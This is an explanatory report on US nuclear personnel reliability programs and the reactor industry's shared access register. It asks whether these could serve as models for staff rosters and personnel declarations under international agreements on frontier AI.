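# Nuclear personnel reliability programs and access registers as models for AI staff rosters

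## What staff rosters do and what an international declaration would need

Organizations that hold nuclear weapons or run reactors decide individually who may work near the dangerous parts, and they keep lists of the people they have approved. In the United States, the Defense Department certifies people for nuclear weapons duties through its Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), and reactor operators share their access decisions through an industry database, the Personnel Access Data System (PADS). Someone who stops meeting the standard loses access. Reliability programs date back to the Cold War, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Insider Threats*, and governments have revised them as their worries changed.

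Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have a similar problem. Some of their staff can reach files that a rival or a foreign intelligence service would like to steal, so a company that wants to protect those files needs to know who has access to what. Governments might want similar information. If two states agreed to limit some kinds of AI development, each would want to know who in the other country could break the agreement. Could other states learn who works on frontier AI from the lists that AI companies keep for their own security? Nuclear programs are a natural place to look for an answer because they have decades of practice with such lists, but they drew theirs up for other purposes.

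### Three kinds of list

A roster is an organization's current list of the named people it has authorized for a defined kind of sensitive access. At a hypothetical AI company called Larkfield, the security team lists the 212 employees who may open the storage system that holds the newest model. When one of them moves to the sales department, the team removes the name and that person's login no longer opens the system.

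An access register is a record of access decisions (granted, denied, withdrawn, ended) that several employers or a regulator can consult. Suppose Larkfield turns down a contractor for inventing a previous job and enters the refusal in a register it shares with four other companies. If the contractor later applies to one of them, its hiring staff can look up the name and find the refusal.

A personnel declaration is a statement by one state to other states, or to an international body, about the people doing a covered kind of work. It may give names or only numbers. Larkfield's home government might report each January that 1,900 people at five companies train large models, and attach the names of the 300 who lead the work.

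Larkfield's roster could be a source for that declaration, but it would need changes. It lists people who can open one storage system, while the declaration concerns people who train models. Some of the 212 people on the roster are system administrators who have never trained a model, and some of Larkfield's best researchers work on small experimental models and do not need to open the system.

### Trust, access and disclosure

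An insider is a person who could use authorized access, authority or knowledge to do harm. The term is not an accusation, and it covers most people with a badge. The three attributes come from *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, voluntary guidance for states published in 2020 by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world. One attribute can be enough, as in the IAEA's example of a headquarters manager who seldom gets near the nuclear material but has the authority to issue a counterfeit delivery order for it. At an AI company, the obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. An executive who has never logged in to the storage system could still order somebody to copy them.

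Discussions of staff lists can easily confuse three separate tasks. An employer has to decide whether a person can be trusted and control what that person can access. The third task is telling an outsider who the staff are.

The IAEA defines a trustworthiness assessment as a check on a person's integrity, honesty and reliability, made before hiring and at intervals afterwards. The employer may look at criminal, financial and medical records, references and what colleagues have noticed, as far as national law allows. It looks for problems such as debt, addiction or a grudge, which could give someone a motive for wrongdoing or make them vulnerable to blackmail.

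Controlling access is mostly a matter of doors, logins and rules about who needs to know what. It is a separate task from deciding whom to trust. An unvetted repair worker may enter a sensitive area with an escort, and a fully vetted employee should stay out of rooms that the job does not require. The two tasks still affect each other. The IAEA wants more frequent and more thorough checks on a network administrator than on someone in human resources, because the administrator has access to more. A roster records that a person both has passed the checks and needs this access.

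Nuclear programs were built for these two tasks, neither of which requires the employer to tell a foreign government anything. The IAEA does suggest that national authorities share what they learn about insider incidents with international agencies where appropriate, but it means trends, weaknesses and good practices rather than staff names. It advises keeping sensitive information confidential, dividing it up, and letting people see only the part they need. So a nuclear roster can work well and still be of no use to outsiders, because they will never see it.

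### Why an outsider would want the names

The case for personnel declarations in an AI agreement rests on the claims that people with the necessary skills are scarce and that inspectors need to know whom to question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt work towards AI much more capable than people at every mental task. The institute regards such AI as a threat to human survival. The draft treaty would have the two governments interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work close to them, and would allow for monitoring where those researchers are employed. It does not spell out a list of names, but monitoring the researchers'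 employment would require identifying them first.

Scher and colleagues think this is feasible given the number of people involved. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and cite a common belief that only some hundreds of them are critical. They reached the rough figure of 5,000 by adding up the people credited on six models, 2,708 in total, and rounding up for companies that publish too little to count. Credits are also an unreliable substitute for a staff list, because companies differ in whom they credit.

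Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion from the inspector's perspective in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six ways for states to check that large AI projects follow agreed rules. Three use AI chips or devices attached to them, and three use people: whistleblower programs, interviews and ordinary national intelligence work. The methods that use people rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret among hundreds of employees. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant employees to a building the inspectors control, so that nobody can tell a whistleblower's visit from a routine one.

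Someone then has to identify the relevant employees, and a cheating state has a strong incentive to lie about who they are. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors look at publications and social media, test whether interviewees know what their jobs would require, and check whether the number of staff is normal for the work. They add that interviewees could expose the deception by admitting to being impostors or mentioning colleagues who are missing.

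Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how much these measures would catch. A government could involve only a few closely watched loyalists in a violation. AI may also take over enough of the engineering that a large project no longer needs hundreds of people, though they expect managers, data center staff and overseers to remain. Both possibilities weaken the case for staff declarations, because a list of names is most useful when many people would have to know about the violation.

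### Correct lists and complete lists

Inspectors can ask whether any state declaration is true and whether it includes everything it should. The IAEA calls these correctness and completeness, and its standard agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons give it both the right and the obligation to verify them (IAEA, 2013). For nuclear material, IAEA training slides tie correctness to the material a state has declared and completeness to the absence of undeclared material.

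The same distinction between correctness and completeness applies to lists of people. A staff list is correct if everyone on it does the covered work and the details given about them are true. It is complete if it includes everyone who does the covered work. Suppose Larkfield declares 300 researchers, each with the right name, job and start date, but leaves out 40 more who work in a rented building across town. The list is correct, but it is badly misleading because it is incomplete.

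Checking the listed entries does little to reveal omissions. If 15 of the 300 entries were false instead, an inspector who picked 60 at random and investigated each would have about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. But even a check of all 300 entries would not include any of the forty missing researchers, because they are not on the roster. The inspector can learn of them only from another source, such as a talkative colleague, a payroll record, or a lease on a building that nobody mentioned.

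The IAEA learned this lesson with nuclear material. Its inspections used to concentrate on the places that states had declared. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons program in Iraq, and in 1995 its governing board reaffirmed that inspections should test whether declarations were complete as well as correct (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021). In its glossary of inspection terms, the IAEA (2022) attributes the change to discoveries of undeclared material at undeclared locations in several states. The agency began to look at each state's nuclear activities as a whole, and in 1997 it adopted a model for additional agreements that gave its inspectors wider legal powers. Even so, according to an article in the IAEA's own *Bulletin*, the agency cannot deal with the completeness problem effectively unless the state cooperates closely.

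Iraq later provided an example involving people rather than material. In 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to the names of everyone "currently and formerly associated" with Iraq's weapons programmes, in a resolution printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). Iraq at first named about 400 experts in biological and chemical weapons, RFE/RL reported, while the records of an earlier UN mission linked more than 3,500 people to those programmes. Some of the 3,500 may have had only a slight connection. Inspectors could still suspect that the list was incomplete, even if every name on it was correct, because they could compare it with an older, independent record. A new field like AI may have no such record.

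### Five tests for a list

How far a list made for security could support a declaration between states depends on five things.

A declaration would first need to define whom it covers, which determines how long the list is. Scher and colleagues compare their few hundred critical people with some 70,000 who attend the top AI conferences and around a million who work for the main chip and hardware companies. The right boundary depends on which violation inspectors want to catch. A company's researchers are likely to know if it lies about how it trained a model. If a state hides a data center, Baker and colleagues point out, the people who know include builders, maintenance crews, chip suppliers and procurement staff, few of whom would appear on a list of AI talent. Even a narrow boundary can produce different counts. Using the published paper on Meta's Llama 3 model, Baker and colleagues counted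 529 contributors, while Scher and colleagues counted 559 authors. The lower count excludes outside collaborators, which may explain part of the gap.

A list also has to be current. The IAEA tells operators to cancel access when a person's job or contract ends, because an old login could still be used to get in. An employer therefore has a security reason to keep its roster up to date, apart from any treaty, whereas a declaration filed once a year can be eleven months out of date. But a roster drops people when they leave, and inspectors often want the names of those people. The Security Council asked Iraq for the names of former as well as current staff, and the draft by Scher and colleagues covers researchers who used to work on restricted topics. An access register may serve better than a roster here, because it keeps a record of access decisions that are no longer in force.

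The risk that outside adversaries will recruit insiders is an obstacle to sharing staff names internationally. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of the people who can reach a company's model weights to choose whom to bribe or blackmail. Scher and colleagues want reports on researchers to protect private information as far as possible, yet their draft also has the treaty's technical body pass everything it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. Names given to that body would therefore reach the two governments with the strongest reasons to misuse them. A declaration that gave only headcounts would avoid this danger, but inspectors could not use it to identify people to interview.

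The IAEA recommends that nuclear operators record every entry and attempted entry to sensitive areas and computer systems, so an operator can compare its roster with these logs. If the logs show a person who is not on the roster, something has gone wrong. This is a good test of a roster, and the operator can run it alone, but a foreign government has no reason to accept the result unless its own inspectors, or an agency it trusts, can see the logs and confirm that nobody has edited them.

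The last test is whom the roster misses even when everyone involved keeps it honestly. A roster of people with access omits those who have the knowledge but never needed access, and people at suppliers and partner organizations who are on another roster or none. It also omits everyone at undeclared sites, which is where a government that meant to cheat would put its best people.

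## The US nuclear weapons programs: how people are certified, watched and removed

The US Defense Department has rewritten the rules of its Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) several times since the Cold War, under one document number, 5210.42. In 1993 it replaced a directive from December 1985 with a new one, and in 2006 it issued a regulation. The manual now in force, the department's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), replaced that regulation and sets out step by step how a unit selects, checks and removes people. Some military documents use the term "personnel reliability assurance" instead, after the new title of the short policy behind the manual, the department's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016).

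Under the 2015 manual, the commander alone is accountable for judging whether people are fit for nuclear duty, and the armed services and their bases may not add their own PRP requirements. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked* describes how Air Force officials rewrote the service's PRP manual so that bases would no longer need to add to it, and to clarify how to judge an airman's physical, emotional and mental fitness. Common rules make rosters comparable across bases because everyone listed is judged by the same standard.

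### Positions come before people

A unit must identify which of its jobs need a certified person and formally designate each one as critical or controlled before assigning anyone to it. The category depends mainly on access and technical knowledge. Access means the opportunity to tamper with or modify a weapon, a critical component or the materials that control its use. Technical knowledge means knowing enough to do something harmful that colleagues could miss during normal work, such as arming a weapon or making it perform worse.

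A critical position gives someone both access to weapons and technical knowledge of them, or the ability to cause a weapon's launch or use, directly or indirectly. People who handle launch codes, targeting materials or emergency messages also hold critical positions. A controlled position gives access without the technical knowledge, or involves guarding weapons or controlling entry to the areas that hold them. Missile crews and bomber pilots hold critical positions, crane operators who move weapons hold controlled ones, and the unit's clerks and cooks need no certification.

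The department wants as few of these positions as the mission allows, and officials must review every year whether the unit needs more or fewer. This can keep the list fairly short. Abrams reported in 1991 that 1,024 of about 5,000 servicemen at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, or roughly one in five, held PRP certification.

A PRP roster omits some people who get near nuclear weapons. A visitor does not count as having access while a certified person who could detect an unauthorized act is escorting or watching them, so a repairer could stand next to a weapon every month and never appear on the roster. Security forces who wait in reserve outside the restricted area are also not in the program. Each military department may write separate reliability rules for the people who guard nuclear weapons and use those in place of the PRP, so the guards may be on a different list.

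Starting with positions lets an auditor see gaps that a list of names alone would not show. If a squadron has 40 designated positions and 31 certified people, the auditor can check whether nine jobs are vacant or uncertified people are doing some of the work.

### How one technician gets onto the list

Sergeant Ruth Pell is an invented Air Force technician whose squadron wants her to replace limited-life parts in nuclear weapons. The position is critical because it gives her both access and technical knowledge.

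Pell's certifying official makes the decision. This is a military or civilian official who is responsible for nuclear operations and has enough personal contact with Pell to keep judging her performance and reliability. The certifying official also holds a PRP position, and a more senior reviewing official normally screens and certifies them first.

The certifying official starts with Pell's security investigation. A critical position requires eligibility for Top Secret information, based on a favorable investigation completed in the past five years. For a controlled position, eligibility for Secret information would be enough. Investigators review her again every five years. If she had returned after more than two years away from government service, she would need a new investigation before starting.

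Next, a competent medical authority, a healthcare provider specially trained for this role, reviews her medical, mental health and dental history for anything that might affect her reliability. Another trained member of the medical staff can do the first reading but has to refer doubtful cases. The medical authority alone decides which facts are relevant and passes those to the certifying official, who decides what they mean for the job. Because Pell is in the military, medical staff may disclose her records for this purpose without her permission. A civilian or contractor would have to sign an authorization.

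The certifying official also reads Pell's personnel file and any other information the base has about her conduct, then interviews her personally. This interview must be separate from the routine briefing for newcomers. It covers the program's standards, her duty to report her own problems, and the fact that she and her colleagues will watch one another. She must also take drug tests. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), the service's own version of the manual, requires certified military personnel to take one every calendar year.

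Some of the criteria are easy to check, such as whether Pell shows the potential to do the technical work. Others leave a lot to the certifying official, who must be satisfied that she has good social adjustment, sound judgment and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". The Department of Defense describes the final decision as an "overall common sense judgment". If Pell is approved, the official certifies her in writing and her personnel records show the assignment. The Air Force also has PRP status codes for its military and civilian personnel databases, so her status appears there too.

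Suppose instead that Pell's Top Secret investigation closed seven years ago and nobody applied to renew it in time. The certifying official can still give her interim certification if the old investigation is less than ten years old, she has had no long break in service, a new investigation is open and she has passed all the other checks. The base must mark her interim status on her access badge and on the entry authorization list, which guards use to decide whom to let in. Her supervisors and the guards who control entry to the exclusion area, the space immediately around the weapons, must also know about it. She may not form a two-person team with anyone else who has only interim certification.

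The interim marking on the entry list shows the guard at the door how far Pell's checks have gone, not just whether she may enter. If her employer could only add or leave out a name, it would have to either keep her from her work for months or treat her as fully checked.

### Continuing evaluation

Pell's certification lasts as long as she does PRP work and meets the standards. The department relies on continuing evaluation to find out if she stops meeting them. Her certifying official must observe her behavior and performance often, on and off duty. Pell must report anything about herself or a certified colleague that might affect reliability or create an unsafe situation. She must also agree to let officials look at records such as police reports, credit reports and mental health files.

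Some people, including part-time members of the National Guard and Reserve, do not work where their certifying official can see them regularly. The official has to compensate, for example with extra interviews, drug tests and credit checks, or by contacting a reservist's civilian employer. The services send such exceptions to the Pentagon for review every year.

The manual lists nine areas for certifying officials to consider: personal conduct, mental health, money, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment and assault, security violations, and misuse of computer systems. For each, it gives reasons for concern and reasons to be lenient. Unexplained wealth, for instance, is a concern because it may come from crime. Debt is also a concern, but an official may be more lenient if it resulted from a medical emergency or a divorce and the person is paying it off.

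The programs protect medical privacy in some cases. A certified person who has been sexually assaulted can report it confidentially. If the medical authority thinks the effects could impair the person's work, it can tell the certifying official that a suspension is necessary without revealing the assault.

Much of this depends on people being candid about problems, even when that could hurt them or their friends. Pell may lose her nuclear duties for a time if she admits that she is drinking too much, or if a friend reports her. The certifying official's frequent contact is a partial safeguard, since a supervisor may notice what nobody has reported. But a person who behaves well at work and hides a problem at home could stay on the roster for a long time.

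### How a name comes off the list

The simplest way for Pell to leave the program is to take a job that does not need certification. Her certification then ends administratively, with no suggestion that she did anything wrong. If she moves to another PRP position, the new certifying official must interview her. Medical staff and officials do not need to screen her records again unless the move also gives her a new reviewing official.

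Suppose the police stop Pell for drunk driving. An alcohol-related incident requires at least a suspension, so she stops her nuclear duties while the certifying official looks into it with the medical authority. The official has to tell Pell and her supervisor the reasons. The suspension can last up to three months at first, and the official can extend it in three-month steps to a maximum of one year. It does not start the permanent removal process. Pell can return if she completes any treatment the medical authority prescribes, her behavior improves and her prognosis is good.

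If a certified person is diagnosed with alcohol use disorder and then fails to take part in treatment, the rules require the certifying official to decertify them, which means withdrawing their certification because of adverse information. The rules also require decertification for drug trafficking, a severe substance use disorder, the loss of a security clearance, or any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks.

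The mandatory list also includes the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person's reliability. This is a matter of opinion that gives the official a great deal of discretion, and two conscientious officials could disagree about the same file. An outside inspector could confirm that the interview took place and the clearance was valid, but would have trouble determining whether Pell deserved to be on the list.

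The certifying official has 15 working days to give Pell written reasons for a decertification. The reviewing official reviews every decertification, can ask Pell and others for more information, and has 15 working days after the review to tell her the outcome. If the reviewing official agrees with the decision, Pell loses the position and the decertification goes on her permanent record. The department calls it disqualification when a candidate fails before being certified.

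Decertification can be reversed. A certifying or reviewing official may request reinstatement once the original reason no longer applies, but the head of the service or agency must approve it. Pell, whose case involved alcohol, would first have to complete intensive treatment, follow an aftercare program strictly for a year and receive a favorable prognosis after a psychological evaluation. She would then go through the initial screening again.

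The PRP therefore produces every kind of entry an access register would contain, but unrelated employers cannot look them up. Pell's decertification is on her permanent military record, but a private company considering her for a job later would have no PRP register to consult.

### Names stay at the base and numbers go to the Pentagon

Each installation has a PRP monitor who runs the program from day to day. The monitor is a sergeant or more senior service member, or a civilian of equivalent grade. The monitor trains people, passes information between commanders and supporting offices, and maintains the installation's PRP roster, which includes Pell's name.

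It does not appear in the annual report. By February 15, each service or agency with a PRP must send the Pentagon its figures for the previous calendar year. The recommended form has spaces only for headcounts, divided by region (the United States, Europe and the Pacific), position type (critical and controlled) and employment category (active duty, Guard and Reserve, civilian and contractor).

| What the service counts | By region | By position type | By employment category | By reason |
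|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with certification | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| People awaiting an investigation or a decision on it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| People decertified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People requalified or reinstated | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

There are nine possible reasons for decertification, and Pell would be counted under alcohol. A complete form contains 416 numbers, including the totals. Pentagon officials use them to look for trends in decertifications and report those trends back to the services. They could see, for example, if one region suddenly removed far more people for financial problems than it used to.

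The form is much weaker evidence that a list is right. A reader can check whether the decertifications under each reason match the overall total. But the form has no line for new certifications or for people who left for ordinary reasons, so a reader cannot trace how one year's total became the next. If a service reports 1,000 certified people one year and 1,010 the next, with 20 decertifications and two reinstatements in between, new certifications must have exceeded ordinary departures by 28. But a reader cannot tell whether 30 people joined and two left or 500 joined and 472 left. A service could also leave out a whole squadron and still submit figures that added up.

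Misuse of computer systems is one of the nine areas that certifying officials consider, but the form's nine reasons omit it and include disqualifying medical conditions instead. An official who removed someone for breaking into a database would have to record it under another heading, perhaps security violations. An AI company would probably want to count such cases separately.

Headcounts do not guarantee anonymity either. If a service had only one contractor in a critical position in Europe, a "1" in that column under mental disorders would disclose the person's medical history to anyone who knew who held the job. A form with fewer categories would protect people better but be less informative.

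The Pentagon can accept these limits because it doesn't need to rely on the form. The services inspect their own programs, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Defense Department body, oversees nuclear inspections and makes PRP assessment visits. States in an AI agreement could divide the information similarly, exchanging numbers and keeping names on site for inspectors to see, though those inspectors might work for a rival.

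### The Energy Department's program

The Department of Energy, which designs and builds US nuclear weapons, has its own Human Reliability Program (HRP). It created the HRP in January 2004 by merging the Personnel Security Assurance Program and the Personnel Assurance Program, so that one set of requirements would apply to the staff of both. The rules are in *Human Reliability Program* (2004), Part 712 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

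The HRP covers people who work with, guard or transport nuclear explosives, and people with access to the quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the department protects most strictly. It also covers people with access to information about weaknesses in the systems that protect these items in transit. Someone who never touches a weapon can therefore need certification because of what they could read, which is closer to the situation of an AI company guarding its model weights. Managers can propose adding other positions that could seriously affect national security, but they must first consider whether tighter locks or procedures would remove the need for certification, and use those if feasible.

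Unlike PRP certification, HRP certification must be renewed at least every 12 months. Each renewal involves a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, an evaluation by management and a check of the person's security file. Certification cannot be renewed without the supervisor's review and the medical assessment. If the security check is late, the certifying official may recertify the person anyway or temporarily remove them until it is finished. An expiry date helps keep a list current because people come off it unless someone renews their certification, whereas the PRP relies on someone noticing a problem.

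The HRP's medical requirements are also more demanding. A PRP candidate gets a mental health consultation if the records are inadequate and the medical authority thinks it necessary. Every HRP candidate takes a psychological test, repeated every third year, and has an interview with a psychologist, repeated every year. The doctor and psychologist must have a description of the person's job before they begin, so that they can judge fitness for particular tasks. People who take five or more consecutive days of sick leave must see the program's medical staff before returning to normal duties.

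Participants face random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year and must report for them within two hours of being notified. People who work on nuclear explosives may not drink in the eight hours before a scheduled shift. The HRP excludes people who have used a hallucinogen in the past five years or had flashbacks from earlier use, whereas the PRP permanently bars anyone who has ever taken a drug that could cause flashbacks. Some participants also undergo a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph test. The Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?* explains that this used to be a general requirement and now applies only to positions that each site designates.

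A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable has to take them off HRP duties immediately and notify management within 24 hours. The person then can't enter the rooms that hold the most sensitive material, even with an escort. Under an ordinary roster, a removed employee could still ask a friend to sign them in as a visitor. Temporary removal is a precaution and is not in itself a reason to cut anyone's pay.

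If the site's federal manager decides to revoke the certification, the employee has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge. At a hearing the employee can call witnesses and bring a lawyer. The employee has to show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification, and the judge ignores evidence of rehabilitation since the manager's decision. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for HRP certification* directs officials to resolve doubts about eligibility against the individual. Either side can appeal to a senior Energy Department official. A PRP member's case, by contrast, normally goes to the next official up the chain, although the services must have procedures that ensure due process.

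### Contractors

Both programs cover employees of private companies, who are the closest equivalent to AI company staff. In the PRP, the contract names a Defense Department official who certifies the contractor's employees, and a government security database lists them. If an employee loses certification, the company learns that it may no longer assign that person to PRP duties.

The HRP gives companies a larger role. It applies to contractors and subcontractors at every level, and a contractor can choose the manager who evaluates its HRP staff. That manager can order a temporary removal. A company may also set stricter employment standards for the people it nominates, which the Defense Department does not let its own services do for the PRP. But only the senior federal manager at the site, or that manager's delegate, can certify people.

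The psychologist may share the results of an HRP evaluation only with the program's designated physician and the site's medical director, and must store psychological records separately from the rest of the medical file. A supervisor learns whether someone can return to work but does not see the interview notes.

In both programs, then, a government official decides whether to certify a private employee. That makes these lists a better basis for a state's declaration than a list that a company draws up alone. Larkfield's home government could pass on the invented company's roster, but it could not vouch for the company's decisions without doing its own checks.

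Part 712 has no equivalent of the Defense Department's installation roster or annual headcount form, though the site's medical director sends headquarters a yearly summary of HRP medical activity. A person can transfer their certification to another site, which verifies that it is current, adds them to its testing program and keeps the original 12-month deadline. The sites must share enough information to do this, but the regulation does not describe a common database.

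### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The PRP's central rules did not change in either year. The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War (DoW), and in July 2026 its *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed the May 2022 amendment as the latest version of the manual. That amendment only updated references and office names. The Air Force made larger revisions in April 2024, when it rewrote its version to simplify the process and include the Space Force.

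The HRP came closer to a significant change. In April 2025 President Trump ordered several agencies to put expiry dates on many of their energy regulations. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), a rule published on May 29, 2026, would have made Part 712 expire after five years unless the energy secretary extended it. Most other regulations in the rule would have had only one year. The department gave the HRP and a few others longer because they help protect its staff, facilities, materials and information.

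The department withdrew the rule on July 9, four days before it was due to take effect, after receiving objections during the comment period. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), critics argued that the department had hardly explained why the regulations should expire, and that the regulations could lapse even if the department failed to hold the public consultations it had promised. An identical proposal was still pending, with no date for a decision. The HRP's text had not changed since the Department of Energy (2023) made technical amendments to reflect a reorganization. If the department adopts the proposal, the HRP will expire unless energy secretaries keep renewing it, for up to five years at a time.

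## The US reactor register: how plants share access decisions

The company that runs a civilian nuclear power plant decides who gets access to it, whereas in both weapons programs a government official makes the final decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, sets the rules and requires the companies to tell one another whom they have approved, turned down or removed. An access register shared by rival AI companies would resemble this arrangement more than either weapons program.

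Reactor companies benefit from sharing access decisions because they use many of the same temporary workers. A plant shuts down to refuel every 18 or 24 months, and each shutdown brings in hundreds of these workers, who then move on to another plant. Without a register, each plant would have to repeat the same checks on the same welders and electricians. A worker removed from one plant for dishonesty could also apply to the next without disclosing it.

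The main rule is section 73.56 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, has the text as of July 2026.

### Who needs authorization

An unescorted access authorization is a reactor operator's decision that a person may enter the protected area, the fenced and guarded part of the site, without an escort. The protected area contains vital areas, such as the control room, with equipment whose failure could expose the public to radiation.

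The rule also applies the same checks to anyone whose duties allow them to take electronic actions that could harm the plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness. This includes people who work remotely, such as a network engineer in an office 200 miles away. AI companies would need a similar rule, because an employee could copy model weights without entering the building that houses them.

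The program also covers guards, alarm station operators and the officials who decide on access. People who handle applicants' personal information, including those who manage the databases, must pass the same checks or similar ones, because someone who can edit the records could let in an accomplice.

### The checks before entry

Nora Quill is a hypothetical valve technician who works for a maintenance contractor. She has never worked at a nuclear plant, and in January she applies for access to one called Alder Point.

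Alder Point cannot start its investigation until Quill signs a consent form, which also allows the plant to share her information. She may withdraw her consent at any time, but doing so ends her application, and other plants can find out that she withdrew and what reason she gave. A plant may deny access to someone who refuses to let it share information with other plants, so in practice no one can work unescorted at a reactor without being in the register.

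The plant verifies Quill's identity by validating her Social Security number and checking her fingerprints. It then looks at what she has done over the past three years. For the most recent year, it contacts every employer, however short the job. For the two years before that, it contacts whichever employer she says she worked for longest in each calendar month. If an employer does not answer within three business days, the plant records this and looks for another source.

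Alder Point also reviews Quill's full credit history and talks to references outside her family and household. Its reviewing official, the person who makes the access decision, considers her entire criminal record. Quill takes a standardized psychological test with cut-off scores that a psychologist or psychiatrist set in advance. She has an interview only if her scores raise a concern, but applicants for critical jobs such as reactor operator always have one. She must also meet separate fitness-for-duty rules on drugs and alcohol.

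The reviewing official can deny Quill access because of one disqualifying fact, but cannot approve her until all the information is in. That information can be used for a decision for only 30 days. Unlike a certifying official in the PRP, the reviewing official does not need regular personal contact with her. The system can therefore handle large numbers of temporary workers, but it relies more on paperwork and reports from other people.

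### Keeping the authorization

Before she starts, Quill must pass an exam on recognizing behavior that could endanger the plant. She takes a refresher about once a year. If she sees a colleague behaving suspiciously, she must report it, and the reviewing official must reassess that colleague's access. If the official has reason to doubt the colleague's reliability, the official withdraws or terminates access while investigating.

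Quill must also report her own legal troubles, apart from minor ones such as speeding tickets. If the police arrest her, the official has to reconsider her status on the day the report arrives.

A worker's supervisor reviews her every year, and the plant repeats the criminal and credit checks every five years. For people in certain critical jobs, the plant repeats those checks every three years and the psychological assessment every five. These jobs include reactor operators, armed guards, security managers and people who search for weapons. They also include network administrators and people who can grant access to others. Their equivalents at an AI company could do a great deal of damage.

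If a required check is overdue, the plant must withdraw the person's access until the check is done. As in the HRP, neglecting a person's file therefore removes them from the list.

### The 31-day list

Even with authorization, Quill may enter a vital area unescorted only if the plant has listed Quill for that area. The list may include only people who still need to be there for their work. A manager or supervisor who directs that work must approve the list, then update and re-approve it at least every 31 days.

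This list is a roster, and it is more current than most. If Quill's pump repairs end the day after a re-approval, her name could stay on the list for another month, until the next re-approval. The weak point is the manager, who may have 80 names to review and could sign the same list every month without reading it. An auditor could test for this by comparing the list with work schedules to see how often people stayed on it after their jobs ended.

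### Leaving, returning and being refused

Quill loses her authorization if she spends more than 30 days in a row outside an approved program. The program does not have to belong to a plant, so her employer could keep her authorization current between jobs by running one that a reactor company has approved.

If she leaves in good standing and later applies to the same plant or another, the checks depend on how long she has been away.

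| Time away | Main requirements on return |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | New consent, personal history and proof of identity |
| 31 to 365 days | Employment check, which the plant may finish up to five business days after restoring access |
| More than 365 days but less than three years | Employment check for the whole period away, and a new psychological assessment |
| Three years or more | The full initial process |

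This leniency does not apply to someone whom another plant has denied access or removed for cause. Section 73.56 bars such a person from protected and vital areas, even with an escort, and from electronic actions that could harm the plant, even under supervision, until they have completed the full initial process. The bar need not be permanent, because a second company can investigate the person from scratch and reach a different conclusion.

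Approvals do not bind other companies in the same way. Birch Creek may rely on Alder Point's investigation of Quill, but its own reviewing official still has to decide whether to admit her. This asymmetry would suit AI companies that distrust each other's standards. Larkfield could join a register without accepting other members' approvals, and would only have to look harder at people another member had rejected. But a company with a grudge against a former employee could make it hard for them to work anywhere in the industry.

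A company that learns something new about a worker has to correct or add to the shared data. If the information could count against the worker, the company must also tell the reviewing official of every program in which the worker currently holds access or authorization, on the day it finds out. If the usual system is down, the company has to send the notice manually as soon as it reasonably can.

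The rule also treats a withdrawal of access caused by a delay differently from a denial. Suppose Alder Point withdraws Quill's access because its own background check is late. It records the withdrawal for other plants to see but may not describe it as a denial. If the check then turns out well, Alder Point must immediately remove anything from her records that could link her to the withdrawal. Otherwise, one plant's administrative delay could count against her when she seeks access at others.

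### PADS and the industry manual

Section 73.56 requires companies to share information but does not name PADS, the industry's shared database. The procedures are in NEI 03-01, a manual named after the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. The industry task force that wrote the manual included members from utilities such as Duke Energy and Exelon and from the reactor builder Westinghouse.

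NEI's *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2014), the fourth revision of the manual, explains that the companies commit to following it when they sign a PADS participation agreement. They also write it into the security plans they file with the NRC, which makes its requirements as enforceable as the agency's own rules. A company that doesn't follow the manual therefore breaks an agreement with its peers and can also face enforcement by the NRC. AI companies could sign a similar agreement with each other, but they would answer only to their peers unless a government made its requirements enforceable too.

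The manual requires companies to follow its criteria when producing any access information they share. An entry is useful to a second plant only if that plant knows what the first one did. If Alder Point counted one phone call as an employment check and Birch Creek insisted on written confirmation, Birch Creek could not safely rely on Alder Point's records.

The shared information covers people who currently have access, people who withdrew an application or their consent, and people in treatment or follow-up testing programs. It also covers people who are currently denied access, including those under the five-year and permanent denials that the NRC requires for some fitness-for-duty violations. Some of this is close to medical information, and the manual has a table of who may see which data.

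Section 73.56 calls a return after 31 to 365 days an "update" and a return after one to three years a "reinstatement", while NEI 03-01 uses the two words the other way round. The time limits are the same in both, but a clerk who went by the label alone could apply the wrong checks.

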